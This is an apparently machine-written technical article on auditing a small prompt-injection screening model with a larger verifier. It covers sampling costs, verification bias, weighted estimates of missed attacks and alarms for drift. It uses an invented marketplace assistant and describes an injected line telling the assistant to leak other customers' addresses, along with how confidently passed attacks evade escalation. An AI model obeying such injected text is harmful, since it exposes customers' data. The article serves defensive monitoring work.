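# Checking a small screening model with a large one: sampled verification, drift and rare new attacks

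## Why a large model checks a sample of a small model's decisions

Online services that handle large volumes of text usually screen it by machine. Mail providers screen messages for spam, social networks screen posts for abuse, and companies that sell access to AI models screen requests for misuse. Screening every item requires a fast, cheap model, so operators often choose a small one trained for that one job. A much larger general-purpose model would often judge the items better, but it can cost tens or hundreds of times as much per item. Many operators therefore use the small model to screen everything and the large model to re-check a random sample of its decisions.

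Operators hope that the sample will warn them when the small model is getting worse and reveal kinds of attack that the small model does not recognise. Sampling is much better suited to the first task than the second, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### A service that screens for prompt injection

An online marketplace might use an AI assistant to answer customers' messages. The assistant reads each message and its attachments, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Anyone can write to it, so anyone can attempt a *prompt injection*, which is text in material a language model reads that acts as an instruction and diverts the model from its task. For instance, an ordinary complaint about a late parcel might be followed by a line telling the assistant to send other customers' addresses to the writer. Such a line can also be in a web page or document that the assistant opens, in which case the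 customer who asked the question may not know it is there.

The marketplace therefore puts a *specialist* in front of the assistant. The specialist is a small, cheap model that has one screening task and decides on every request. Requests it judges harmless and lets through are *passed* items, and requests it stops are *blocked* items. A *verifier*, which is a large general model, re-checks some of the specialist's decisions.

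A model's *recall* is the share of real attacks it catches, and its *miss rate* is the share it lets through. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is an attack. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, tested small and large models on a deliberately hard collection of prompt injections. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, took 44 milliseconds per item on average and missed 93% of the attacks at its default threshold. The general model GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds and missed 17%.

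Since September 2026, vendors have been selling a new class of model to replace the specialist. A *decision model* reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers (is this message an injection attempt, yes or no?), then returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The start-up TypeSafe released the first, Jev. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) lists guardrails among Jev's uses, along with the detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules. Cloudflare released Clef on October 1. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft's model as a tool for routing, classification and verification. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced general availability of a similar product on October 22. By late November, Spring (2026), which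 maintains a Java software framework, had added decision models to its AI library, with a guardrail as one of two worked examples.

These models are specialists only in a loose sense, because the operator states the task in a question instead of training a model for it. "Small" also describes their cost better than their size, since the larger version of Clef has 27 billion parameters. Like older classifiers, they don't explain their decisions. If Jev marks a message as spam, nothing in the output shows which features of the message led to that, which Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, calls a step back towards the black box. An operator can therefore judge such a model only by comparing its verdicts with better ones.

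### Three uses of the verifier

The marketplace could run the verifier on all traffic, on the items that the specialist finds doubtful, or on a random sample.

Running the large model on every request is the safest choice, and its cost is the easiest to estimate. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) timed and priced a set of judging tasks and found that 1,000 judgments cost $0.044 with Jev and $12.18 with OpenAI's GPT-6. At those rates, a million requests a day would cost about $44 with Jev and $12,200 with GPT-6. Injection screening is a different task with texts of different length, so the dollar figures would differ, but the cost ratio would probably be of the same order. Customers would also wait some seconds for the large model to finish before the assistant began reading their requests.

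*Escalation* means sending an item to the verifier because the specialist has low confidence in its decision or flags the item as suspicious. It works well for ordinary judging. Li and colleagues used Jev's decisions where its confidence was high and sent the remaining 31% of cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 test pairs, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The saving depends on the cheap model having low confidence in the cases it gets wrong.

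Attacks make that condition harder to meet. An attacker wants the message to look ordinary, and the specialist may have no doubt about an attack unlike anything in its training data. In any such arrangement, as Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) write in *Escalate or Close*, "an attack the fast tier closes is never examined". In the figures from Lan and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 gave the 39,119 attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 0.0107, so no practical threshold would have escalated most of them. To bring the whole system's misses down to 1%, the researchers had to escalate more than 91% of all inputs.

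That last figure comes from a test set in which 88% of the items were attacks, so it is not a good estimate for a real inbox. Specialists also differ widely in how often they are confidently wrong, and some decision models escalate nearly all attacks from families held out of the operator's own data. The gap exists regardless, because escalation skips whatever the specialist confidently passes.

The *audit sample* closes that gap in principle. It is a set of decisions drawn at random, with known probabilities, and sent to the verifier. The draw doesn't depend on the specialist's confidence, so an attack that the specialist passed at 99% confidence is as likely to be checked as any other passed item. The *sampling rate* is the share of decisions that enters the sample. The verifier can check stored copies, so no customer waits for it, but a passed attack has already reached the assistant by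 the time the verifier reads it.

A service can use escalation and an audit sample together. The sample then matters most for the items that escalation never touches.

### What the sample costs

Let c_s be the specialist's cost per request, c_v the verifier's, and r the sampling rate. Every request pays for the specialist and a fraction r of them also pays for the verifier, so the average cost per request is

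C = c_s + r × c_v

If the specialist takes 1 unit per decision and the verifier takes 50, checking a 1% sample brings the average to 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5 units per decision. A 10% sample would bring it to 6, and using the verifier alone for every decision would take 50.

A cost ratio of 50 is on the low side for current decision models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three general models cost 29, 66 and 325 times as much as Jev on the same material, and the prices in Li and colleagues give a ratio of 277. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill) for Claude Fable 5.2, a current frontier model. That is 190 times Jev's $0.042, before any output is billed. Older specialists show similar gaps. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta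 and colleagues, 2026) reports that two fine-tuned language models cost 45 and 80 times as much per request as a simple statistical classifier on an ordinary processor. Once the ratio passes 100, checking a 1% sample costs more than running the specialist. At a ratio of 277, the total is 3.77 units, still a small fraction of the cost of full checking.

The ratio can also be low. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), the cheap general model GPT-6 Luna cost only about three times as much as Jev for classification, $0.29 against $0.09 per 1,000 requests. An operator could afford to run it on everything. But its accuracy there was 75.6% against Jev's 75.5%, and a verifier that is no better than the specialist is a weak check on it. (On judging tasks the general models did come out ahead, so the answer depends on the task.)

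*Our Own Jev* (2026) argues that a small in-house judge takes so little compute that it should run on every session, rather than on "a sample one hopes is representative". The paper's judge could get through 148,000 records in about seven hours on one graphics processor. This seems right as advice about where to use a small model, but the judge is then the specialist, and someone still has to check a sample of its verdicts. If that sample is drawn at random with known probabilities, the sampling error can be calculated, so the checker doesn't have to hope the sample is representative.

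### Silent failures and drift

A customer may complain when the specialist blocks a harmless message, but usually nobody reports an attack that it passes. The marketplace's log records the specialist's verdicts on passed messages, but not whether they were correct. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% without producing any error signal. Labels rarely arrive in real time, and a periodic offline test may reveal the drop only days or weeks later.

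The count of blocked items doesn't show what share of attacks the specialist catches. Suppose it correctly blocks 900 attacks a day. Its recall is 90% if there were 1,000 attacks, but only 50% if there were 1,800. Distinguishing these cases requires checking items the specialist passed, and the audit sample provides labels for a few of them. The *disagreement rate* is the share of audited decisions on which the verifier and specialist differ. Because either model may be wrong, a disagreement often goes to *adjudication*, a final decision usually made by a trained person.

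*Drift* is a change over time, in the traffic or in what counts as a violation, that makes a fixed model less accurate. A frozen specialist does not itself change. The same message gets the same score in December as in June, and the trouble comes from outside:

- **Changed traffic.** The marketplace opens in Portugal, or starts to accept scanned documents. Harmless messages now look unlike the ones in the training data.
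- **Changed attacks.** Attackers abandon wording that the specialist blocks and try something else. The specialist's own success drives this change.
- **Changed policy.** The marketplace decides that asking the assistant to reveal its instructions now counts as an attack. Yesterday's correct pass becomes today's miss, although the messages are the same.

If x is a request and y is its true label, a change in traffic is a change in P(x), a change in policy is a change in P(y | x), and a change in attacks is a change in P(x | y = attack). When attacks are rare, a change in attacks may barely affect P(x), so it is the hardest of the three to detect from traffic alone. New traffic and new attacks call for new training examples, while a new policy calls for new labels on old examples or, with a decision model, perhaps only a reworded question.

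A specialist model rented from a vendor may behave differently over time even if its weights stay the same. Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input* announces that the hosted version of its smallest text model now accepts 24K tokens per request, down from 64K, with no change to the weights. Only 0.24% of requests had exceeded the new limit, but that would be 2,400 a day in a service that handles a million. Kisielewicz and colleagues also found that Jev can answer the same request differently from one call to the next.

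Operators can watch for changes of this sort by repeatedly testing the specialist and the verifier on a *gold set*, a fixed set of items with trusted labels. Because the items in a gold set never change, the marketplace needs items from current traffic to detect a change in the messages.

### Two jobs for one sample

Measuring drift means checking whether the specialist misses a larger share of attacks this month than last. The marketplace does not need to see every missed attack, because each one in the sample can represent others like it. It needs a random sample with enough attacks to estimate the rate, and a verifier that applies the same standard throughout. It can wait a few days for the result.

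A *novel attack* is an attack of a kind not reflected in the specialist's training data or thresholds. It may consist of a handful of requests, and catching it depends on checking those particular requests. With a 1% sample, each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reaching the verifier, however dangerous it is. The verifier must then recognise what the specialist missed, and do so soon, because the assistant has already acted on the request. The marketplace could sample more heavily from, say, new accounts, which may help it find attacks. Measurements from that sample are valid only if the operator knows the selection probabilities and corrects for them.

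### The running example

The following invented figures illustrate these demands. The marketplace receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. The specialist has a recall of 90% and blocks so few harmless requests that nearly all of the million requests pass. The verifier re-checks a random 1% of the requests that pass.

| Quantity | Per day |
|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 |
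| Attacks | 1,000 |
| Attacks that the specialist blocks | 900 |
| Attacks that the specialist passes | 100 |
| Passed items in the audit sample | about 10,000 |
| Missed attacks in the audit sample, on average | 1 |
| Harmless sampled items that the verifier flags, on average | about 10 |

The last two rows assume that the verifier catches every attack it sees and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Real verifiers do worse on both measures. The GPT-5.5 judge in the eBay study wrongly flagged 13% of harmless items, which would mean 1,300 false alarms in a daily sample of 10,000. Everyday mail should be easier, because that test set had many harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Since the example assumes a near-perfect verifier, any difficulty that remains comes from the size of the sample and the rarity of attacks.

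## The statistics of estimating what the specialist misses

The specialist's recall depends on two counts: B, the attacks it blocked, and M, the attacks it missed.

recall = B / (B + M)

In the running example, B is 900 a day and M is 100, so recall is 90%. The marketplace can find B by reviewing the blocked messages. It has to estimate M from a sample, because the missed attacks are scattered among about 999,000 passed messages a day.

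### Labels from suspicious items only

An operator that already escalates doubtful items has verifier labels for them and might use those labels to compute recall. Suppose that 20 of the 100 missed attacks scored just below the blocking threshold, so the marketplace escalated them and the verifier caught them. The marketplace then knows of 920 attacks, of which the specialist blocked 900. Recall appears to be 98% because the calculation omits the 80 attacks that the specialist passed with confidence.

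More data of the same kind doesn't help, and the figure doesn't reliably fall when the specialist gets worse. If attackers find a wording that the specialist passes with full confidence, and the specialist now blocks only 800 of 1,000 attacks, the marketplace may still know of only 20 misses. The calculation then gives 800 out of 820, which also rounds to 98%.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors tend to order the definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose screening test was abnormal, so they seldom learn about disease in the others. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

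| Screening result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the screening test caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal test results and only 40 of the 400 with normal results. A correction by Begg and Greenes scales each group up to its full size. Biopsies found disease in 50 of the 75 patients with abnormal results, which implies about 67 cases among all 100. They found disease in 5 of the 40 with normal results, which implies about 50 cases among all 400. The corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

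The correction assumes that, within each group, the biopsied patients resemble the rest. This assumption fails if doctors chose the 40 because of other symptoms. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore passes on the advice to verify a random sample of the patients who screen negative. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification bias the investigators had not recognised.

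*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that a test's predictive values stay unbiased under selective checking if the decision to verify depended only on the test result. The marketplace can therefore estimate what share of blocks were justified by checking only blocked messages, but it cannot estimate the specialist's recall that way.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

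The audit sample provides the remedy, because each attack found in it can stand for the ones the draw left out. If message i had probability π_i of entering the audit sample, an attack found there counts as 1/π_i attacks. The estimated number of misses is

M̂ = Σ 1/π_i

where the sum runs over the audited passed messages that are attacks. At a sampling rate of 1%, each one counts as 100. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

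The estimate is right on average because each missed attack enters the sample with probability π_i and adds 1/π_i when it does, so its average contribution is exactly 1. The contributions of all the missed attacks therefore add up to M on average, however the attacks are distributed. The marketplace must record the probabilities when it makes the draw, and none of them may be zero. Begg and Greenes's correction uses the same arithmetic, with weights of 100/75 and 400/40, but the doctors have to infer the probabilities from who had a biopsy, while the marketplace sets them.

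The audit probabilities needn't be equal. Suppose new accounts send 10% of messages but 60 of the 100 missed attacks, and the marketplace audits 5% of their messages and 0.5% of everyone else's. That is about 9,500 audits a day, close to the number at a flat 1% rate. On average, the sample contains 3 missed attacks from new accounts and 0.2 from others. Weighting each by the inverse of its audit rate gives 3 × 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 100. Ignoring the weights and multiplying 3.2 by the overall ratio of messages to audits would give about 337.

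The tilted sample finds three times as many attacks as a flat one of the same size, but its estimate of M is hardly more precise, with a standard error of about 95 misses a day instead of 102. Most of the uncertainty comes from the established accounts, where each attack found adds 200 to the estimate. Tilting helps find attacks to study, but it improves the estimate only to the extent that the operator guesses correctly where the misses are.

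Unweighted figures can be badly wrong when a sample over-represents some kinds of cases. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set for detecting money laundering that keeps every illicit transaction and two legitimate ones for each. In that set, a model that flags everything is right about 33.3% of the time. On the full data it is right 0.123% of the time, and weighting the sampled transactions recovers that figure. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's content-review system, which weights audited items in the same way to estimate its miss rate.

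Passed and blocked messages need separate samples. A flat 1% sample of all traffic would contain about 10,000 passed messages but only 9 blocked ones, too few to check whether the blocks were justified. The marketplace could instead audit 1% of the passed messages and 100 of the roughly 900 blocked ones, giving each audited message a weight of 100 if it was passed and 9 if it was blocked. Verifier errors also matter more among passed messages. Nearly all blocked messages are attacks, so an occasional wrong verdict changes B very little. Only one in 10,000 passed messages is an attack, so wrong verdicts can outnumber real attacks even if the verifier is rarely wrong.

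### Ten false alarms for each missed attack

On an average day in the running example, the verifier flags about 11 audited messages, and only 1 of them is a missed attack. If the marketplace counts all 11 as missed attacks and multiplies by 100, it estimates that the specialist missed 1,100 attacks. Recall then appears to be 900/2,000, or 45%, when it is really 90%.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that when 0.1% of items are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. The problem is worse for the marketplace because the specialist has already removed most of the attacks, and a larger share of the verifier's flags will be false as the specialist improves.

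If the verifier's error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. Let θ be the true share of attacks among passed messages, s the verifier's recall and f its false positive rate. The verifier flags a share s of the attacks and a share f of the rest, so the share it flags in total is

q = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the example, q is 0.11%, f is 0.1% and s is 1, so θ is 0.01%, or 100 misses a day.

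The trouble is the subtraction. The flag rate and the false positive rate are nearly equal, so a small error in f becomes a large error in the difference:

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected misses per day | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flags at face value) | 1,100 | 45% |
| 0.08% | 300 | 75% |
| 0.10% | 100 | 90% |
| 0.12% | −100 | 113% |

Estimating f to within 0.02 percentage points, the range across the last three rows, would take about 96,000 harmless messages with trusted labels, far more than most gold sets contain.

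Impossible results like these occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether recommended films were in a catalogue. On one dataset, only three labels were available to estimate one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected results were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. That is harmless for a single estimate, but it would bias an average of daily estimates upward, because negative values would no longer offset the overestimates.

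The error rates may also change between the gold set and live traffic. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge the answers of two other models, and corrected both sets of verdicts with error rates measured on only one set. On biology questions, the corrected comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the quantity s − f, known as Youden's J, before trusting a correction, because the formula divides by it. This check is sensible when the thing being measured is common, but it would not protect the marketplace, whose verifier has a J of 0.999, because the weak point there is the formula's numerator.

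### Adjudicating the flags

A trained person can read all 11 flagged messages in a few minutes. If that person confirms one attack and rejects ten false alarms, the estimate is 1 × 100 = 100 misses, and it no longer depends on f. The marketplace gets a better estimate from 11 human decisions a day than from a gold set of 96,000 messages. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in another setting. The interval around its corrected estimate included zero, and it warns that the correction does not replace auditing the items themselves where that is feasible.

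Adjudication would be better than the correction even if f were known exactly, because the number of false alarms varies by chance. In a month the verifier flags about 330 sampled messages, of which 30 are attacks. Subtracting the 300 expected false alarms leaves 30, but a count of 330 varies randomly by about ±36 at the 95% level, which is more than the number of attacks being estimated. With adjudication, only the variation in the 30 attacks remains, about ±11.

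However, an adjudicator who wrongly upholds one false alarm in twenty adds half an attack a day to the sample, which raises the estimate from 100 to 150. Showing the adjudicator the verifier's verdict makes such errors more likely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports this weakness in its own labels, because the labeling form displayed the judge's answer. The marketplace could hide the verdict and mix some unflagged messages into the queue.

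Thirty confirmed misses in a month determine the miss rate to about ±36%, since 1.96 × √30 / 30 = 0.36. In the example, this puts the monthly number of misses between roughly 1,900 and 4,100, and recall between 87% and 93%. This is enough to distinguish a specialist with 90% recall from one with 70%, but not from one with 88%. Reducing the error to ±10% requires about 384 confirmed misses, which would take nearly 13 months at a 1% sampling rate or one month at 13%. At the costs assumed earlier, sampling at 13% would raise the average cost per request from 1.5 units to about 7.4.

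The marketplace can learn very little from a single day's sample. On 37% of days the sample contains no missed attacks, and the estimated recall is 100%. On another 26% it contains two or more, and the estimate is 82% or lower. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published medical studies. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected recall of 100% because no misses were observed. A single observed miss would have lowered it to 70%.

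Adjudication also can't recover attacks that the verifier failed to flag, because nobody looks at them. If the verifier catches 80% of the attacks in the sample, the marketplace will estimate a recall of 92% and 80 misses a day instead of 100. Sampling error aside, the adjudicated estimates are therefore a lower bound on misses and an upper bound on recall.

In the extreme case, the verifier flags nothing, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less whatever error rates one puts into it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the automated judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

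Correcting the estimate for attacks that the verifier also misses requires the verifier's recall on the specialist's misses, which is much harder to measure than its recall on a gold set of known attacks. The two recalls can differ widely because the attacks in the audit sample have already got past one model, and different language models often make the same mistakes. For example, suppose the verifier catches all 900 attacks that the specialist blocks but only 50 of the 100 that it passes. The verifier's recall on a representative gold set is 95%, and dividing by 0.95 raises the estimate of missed attacks only from 50 to about 53, when the true number is 100.

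### Prediction-powered inference

The obvious way to find the verifier's own misses is to have people label some messages that it did not flag. *Prediction-powered inference* is a general method for combining a few human labels with many machine labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many predictions from a model and few real measurements. Let v be the verifier's verdict (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) and y the human label. The verifier judges N messages, and a person labels a separate random set of n messages that the verifier has judged as well. The estimate is

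θ̂ = (mean of v over the N messages) − (mean of v − y over the n messages)

The second term measures how far the verifier overstates the rate of attacks, counting both kinds of error. The 95% interval is approximately

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ²_(v−y)/n + σ²_v/N)

where each σ² is a variance. The method assumes nothing about the verifier's accuracy. A bad verifier makes the interval wide but doesn't invalidate it, provided that n is large enough for the approximation. It does require that the human labels are correct, that the n messages come at random from the same traffic as the N, and that nobody used them to train or tune the verifier.

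For rare attacks, the basic version can be worse than ignoring the verifier. Suppose the verifier reads 300,000 passed messages in a month and a person labels 1,000 at random. The human label, y, is positive for one message in 10,000, but the verifier's label, v, differs from it on one in 1,000, so v − y has ten times the variance of y. The standard error is about 1,000 misses a day, compared with about 320 from the 1,000 human labels alone. Both errors are too large to give a useful estimate if the true figure is 100 a day.

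*PPI++* (2023) repairs this defect by adding a tuning factor λ that sets how much weight the machine labels get:

θ̂ = (mean of y over the n) + λ × (mean of v over the N − mean of v over the n)

At λ = 0 the verifier has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula reduces to the basic version. The best value in the example is about 1/11, roughly the share of the verifier's flags that are correct. At that value the standard error is only about 5% smaller than with human labels alone, so the method is safe here but barely improves the estimate.

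Published comparisons look more favourable because they concern common outcomes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, in large samples, even the basic prediction-powered estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect. On human votes between pairs of chatbots, PPI++ gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The true rates in those votes were close to 50%. The lowest rate in the simulations was 10%, which is a thousand times the rate of attacks among the marketplace messages that the specialist passed.

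Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because it stays valid when the labelled set has a different base rate from the traffic. This matters for gold sets, which usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. If half the gold set were attacks and the verifier missed 20% of them, the basic prediction-powered formula would put the specialist's misses at about 100,000 a day. The choice therefore depends mainly on where the human labels come from. Prediction-powered inference suits labels drawn at random from current traffic. If the labels come from a separate gold set, only Rogan–Gladen is suitable, and it assumes that the verifier makes errors at the same rates on the gold set and the traffic, which Fiedler's results cast doubt on.

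A better use of human time is to label the messages where the answer is most in doubt. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose items for human labelling with a probability that rises with the uncertainty of the label and never falls below a fixed minimum, then weight each chosen item by one over that probability. On the chatbot votes, they needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Their intervals also remain valid if the operator looks at the results every day and stops when satisfied. But the proof assumes a fixed population, so it does not cover traffic that drifts.

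Adjudicating every flagged message and a random 1% of the unflagged messages in the audit sample follows the same principle. In a month the marketplace would label about 330 flagged messages and 3,000 unflagged ones. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the verifier misses attacks, but it varies widely from month to month. An attack found among the unflagged messages had a 1% chance of entering the audit sample and then a 1% chance of reaching a person, so it counts as 10,000 misses. With a verifier that catches 80% of attacks, people would find such an attack about once in 17 months, and in all the other months the estimate would be too low.

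Finding no attack in 3,000 unflagged messages makes an attack rate above about 0.1% unlikely, since at that rate the chance of finding none is only 5%. But 0.1% of the passed messages is 1,000 attacks a day. Added to the 100 that the verifier found, they would put the specialist's recall at 45%. To lower that limit to 100 hidden attacks a day, people would have to read 30,000 unflagged messages and find no attacks.

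## The statistics of noticing drift

The marketplace needs about a month of audits to estimate recall to within a few percentage points. It can notice a sharp fall in recall much sooner, because it only has to show that audits are finding missed attacks more often than usual.

### From daily counts to an alarm

An alarm needs a baseline number of disagreements for a normal day. In the running example, the verifier flags 11 of the roughly 10,000 passed messages sampled each day, a disagreement rate of 0.11%, and adjudication confirms 1 of the 11 as a missed attack. Both counts vary by chance. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, which gives 3.3 for daily flags and 1 for confirmed misses.

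Suppose attackers change their wording and recall falls from 90% to 70%. The specialist now passes 300 attacks a day instead of 100, and the sample contains 3 of them on average instead of 1. The marketplace wants a threshold that the count crosses only 5% of the time if nothing has changed (the false alarm rate) and 80% of the time if recall has fallen this far (the power). Let λ₀ be the normal daily count, λ₁ the count after the change and d the number of days. With no change, the total exceeds λ₀d + 1.645√(λ₀d) about 5% of the time. After the change, it exceeds λ₁d − 0.842√(λ₁d) about 80% of the time. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for d gives

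d = [(1.645√λ₀ + 0.842√λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀)]²

For confirmed misses, λ₀ is 1 and λ₁ is 3, so d is 2.4, which rounds up to 3 days. The marketplace would raise an alarm if it confirmed seven or more misses in three days, compared with the usual three. If it counts raw flags instead, λ₀ is 11 and λ₁ is 13, and detection takes 18 days. The rise is 2 a day in both cases, but the ten daily false alarms add random variation that makes it harder to detect.

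The time needed to detect a change grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. With adjudication, a fall in recall to 80% takes 8 days to detect, and a fall to 88% takes 165. Raising the sampling rate to 13% would cut the 165 days to about 13.

The same equation gives the minimum detectable change for a fixed amount of data. When the change is small, √λ₁ is close to √λ₀, and the equation reduces to

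λ₁ − λ₀ ≈ 2.49 × √(λ₀/d)

Equivalently, if the normal rate is p, a sample of n messages can reveal a rise of about 2.49√(p/n), so detecting a rise half as large requires four times as many messages. The table below uses the full equation for 7 and 30 days. For a single day, it uses exact Poisson probabilities because the counts are too small for the approximation.

| Days of data | Detectable fall in recall, flags adjudicated | Detectable fall in recall, raw flags |
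|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% to 45% | none |
| 7 | 90% to 79% | 90% to 57% |
| 30 | 90% to 85% | 90% to 75% |

If the specialist caught no attacks at all, the daily sample would contain about 20 flags instead of 11, and a one-day test would raise an alarm only 70% of the time.

These figures assume that the marketplace knows its baseline exactly. With thirty normal days of data, it can estimate the average number of raw flags only to within about ±1.2 a day, more than half the rise of 2 that it is trying to detect. Dobi and colleagues account for this uncertainty in their formula for Pinterest, which compares two seven-day averages. Both averages vary by chance, which doubles the variance. If the marketplace compared two periods of equal length, each would have to last 4 days with adjudication or 35 days with raw flags.

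The figures also assume that days are independent and that only sampling makes the count vary. Dobi and colleagues warn that real series are autocorrelated, so high days tend to follow high days, and they treat their formula as a best case. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.3 and decays geometrically with the gap between days, the variance of a seven-day average is 68% larger than the formula gives. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, inconsistent labels and changes in the mix of topics caused more of the daily variation than sampling did, so a larger sample helps little there.

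Day-to-day variation in the true number of missed attacks doesn't matter much with the marketplace's 1% sample. If that number has a standard deviation of 50, the variance of the sampled count rises only from 1 to 1.25. With a 13% sample, it would rise from 13 to 55. An operator with a large sample should therefore set its alarm threshold from the variation in its own past data, since the Poisson formula would give far too many alarms.

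### Checking every day

The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. If the marketplace tests each day's sample, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and it can expect about 18 false alarms in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the problem by simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated a lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It met that standard when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

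One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the tests. A scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined gives the i-th test a fraction 6/(π²i²) of the total, and these fractions add up to 1 over an unlimited number of tests. By day 30, the marketplace could raise an alarm only on a result that would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The scheme controls false alarms, but it is stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for successive tests sharing most of their data, and this delays real alarms.

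#### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories have long used a better method, the *cumulative-sum chart* or CUSUM. If x_i is the number of confirmed misses on day i, the chart tracks

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − k)

and the operator raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. The constant k lies between the normal count and the count after the change. On most normal days x is below k and S stays near zero, while after a lasting rise S climbs. With k = 2 and h = 4, for example, daily counts of 1, 0, 4, 2 and 4 give S values of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the alarm comes on the fifth day.

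For normally distributed measurements, the best k is halfway between the old mean and the new one. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, a chart with this k detects the target change sooner than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms. For Poisson counts, the corresponding value is (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀). In the example this is 1.82, which the marketplace can round to 2.

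With k = 2 and h = 4, the chart would give the marketplace a false alarm about once in 540 days and detect the fall to 70% recall in 4.4 days on average. Applying the seven-misses rule to consecutive three-day blocks would detect the fall slightly sooner, in 3.8 days, but would give a false alarm about every 90 days, six times as often.

CUSUM charts have the largest advantage when a change is small and lasting. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares one with a chart that judges each measurement separately and signals at three standard deviations:

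| Shift in the mean | Separate measurements | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (average time to a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The rise in raw flags from 11 to 13 a day is a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. A CUSUM on raw flags, set to give a false alarm every 540 days, would take about 20 days to detect it, so a better chart doesn't make up for skipping adjudication.

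Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for unequal performance between groups of patients, tried three limits on 48 runs, each with an artificial shift. Raising the limit from 4 to 8 standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. It also reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38 and increased the average delay from 1.5 to 2.9 time windows. That looks like a good trade-off, though an operator might not accept it if missed attacks do serious harm.

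Traffic volume also varies, and a fixed limit gives more false alarms on busy days. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) recommends recalculating the limit by simulation as the sample size changes, so that the chance of a false alarm stays constant.

#### Tests that are valid at every look

A CUSUM will always give a false alarm eventually. A *sequential test* can limit the chance of ever giving one, however often the operator looks. For the marketplace, such a test starts with the number 1 and multiplies it each day by

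3^x × e^(−2)

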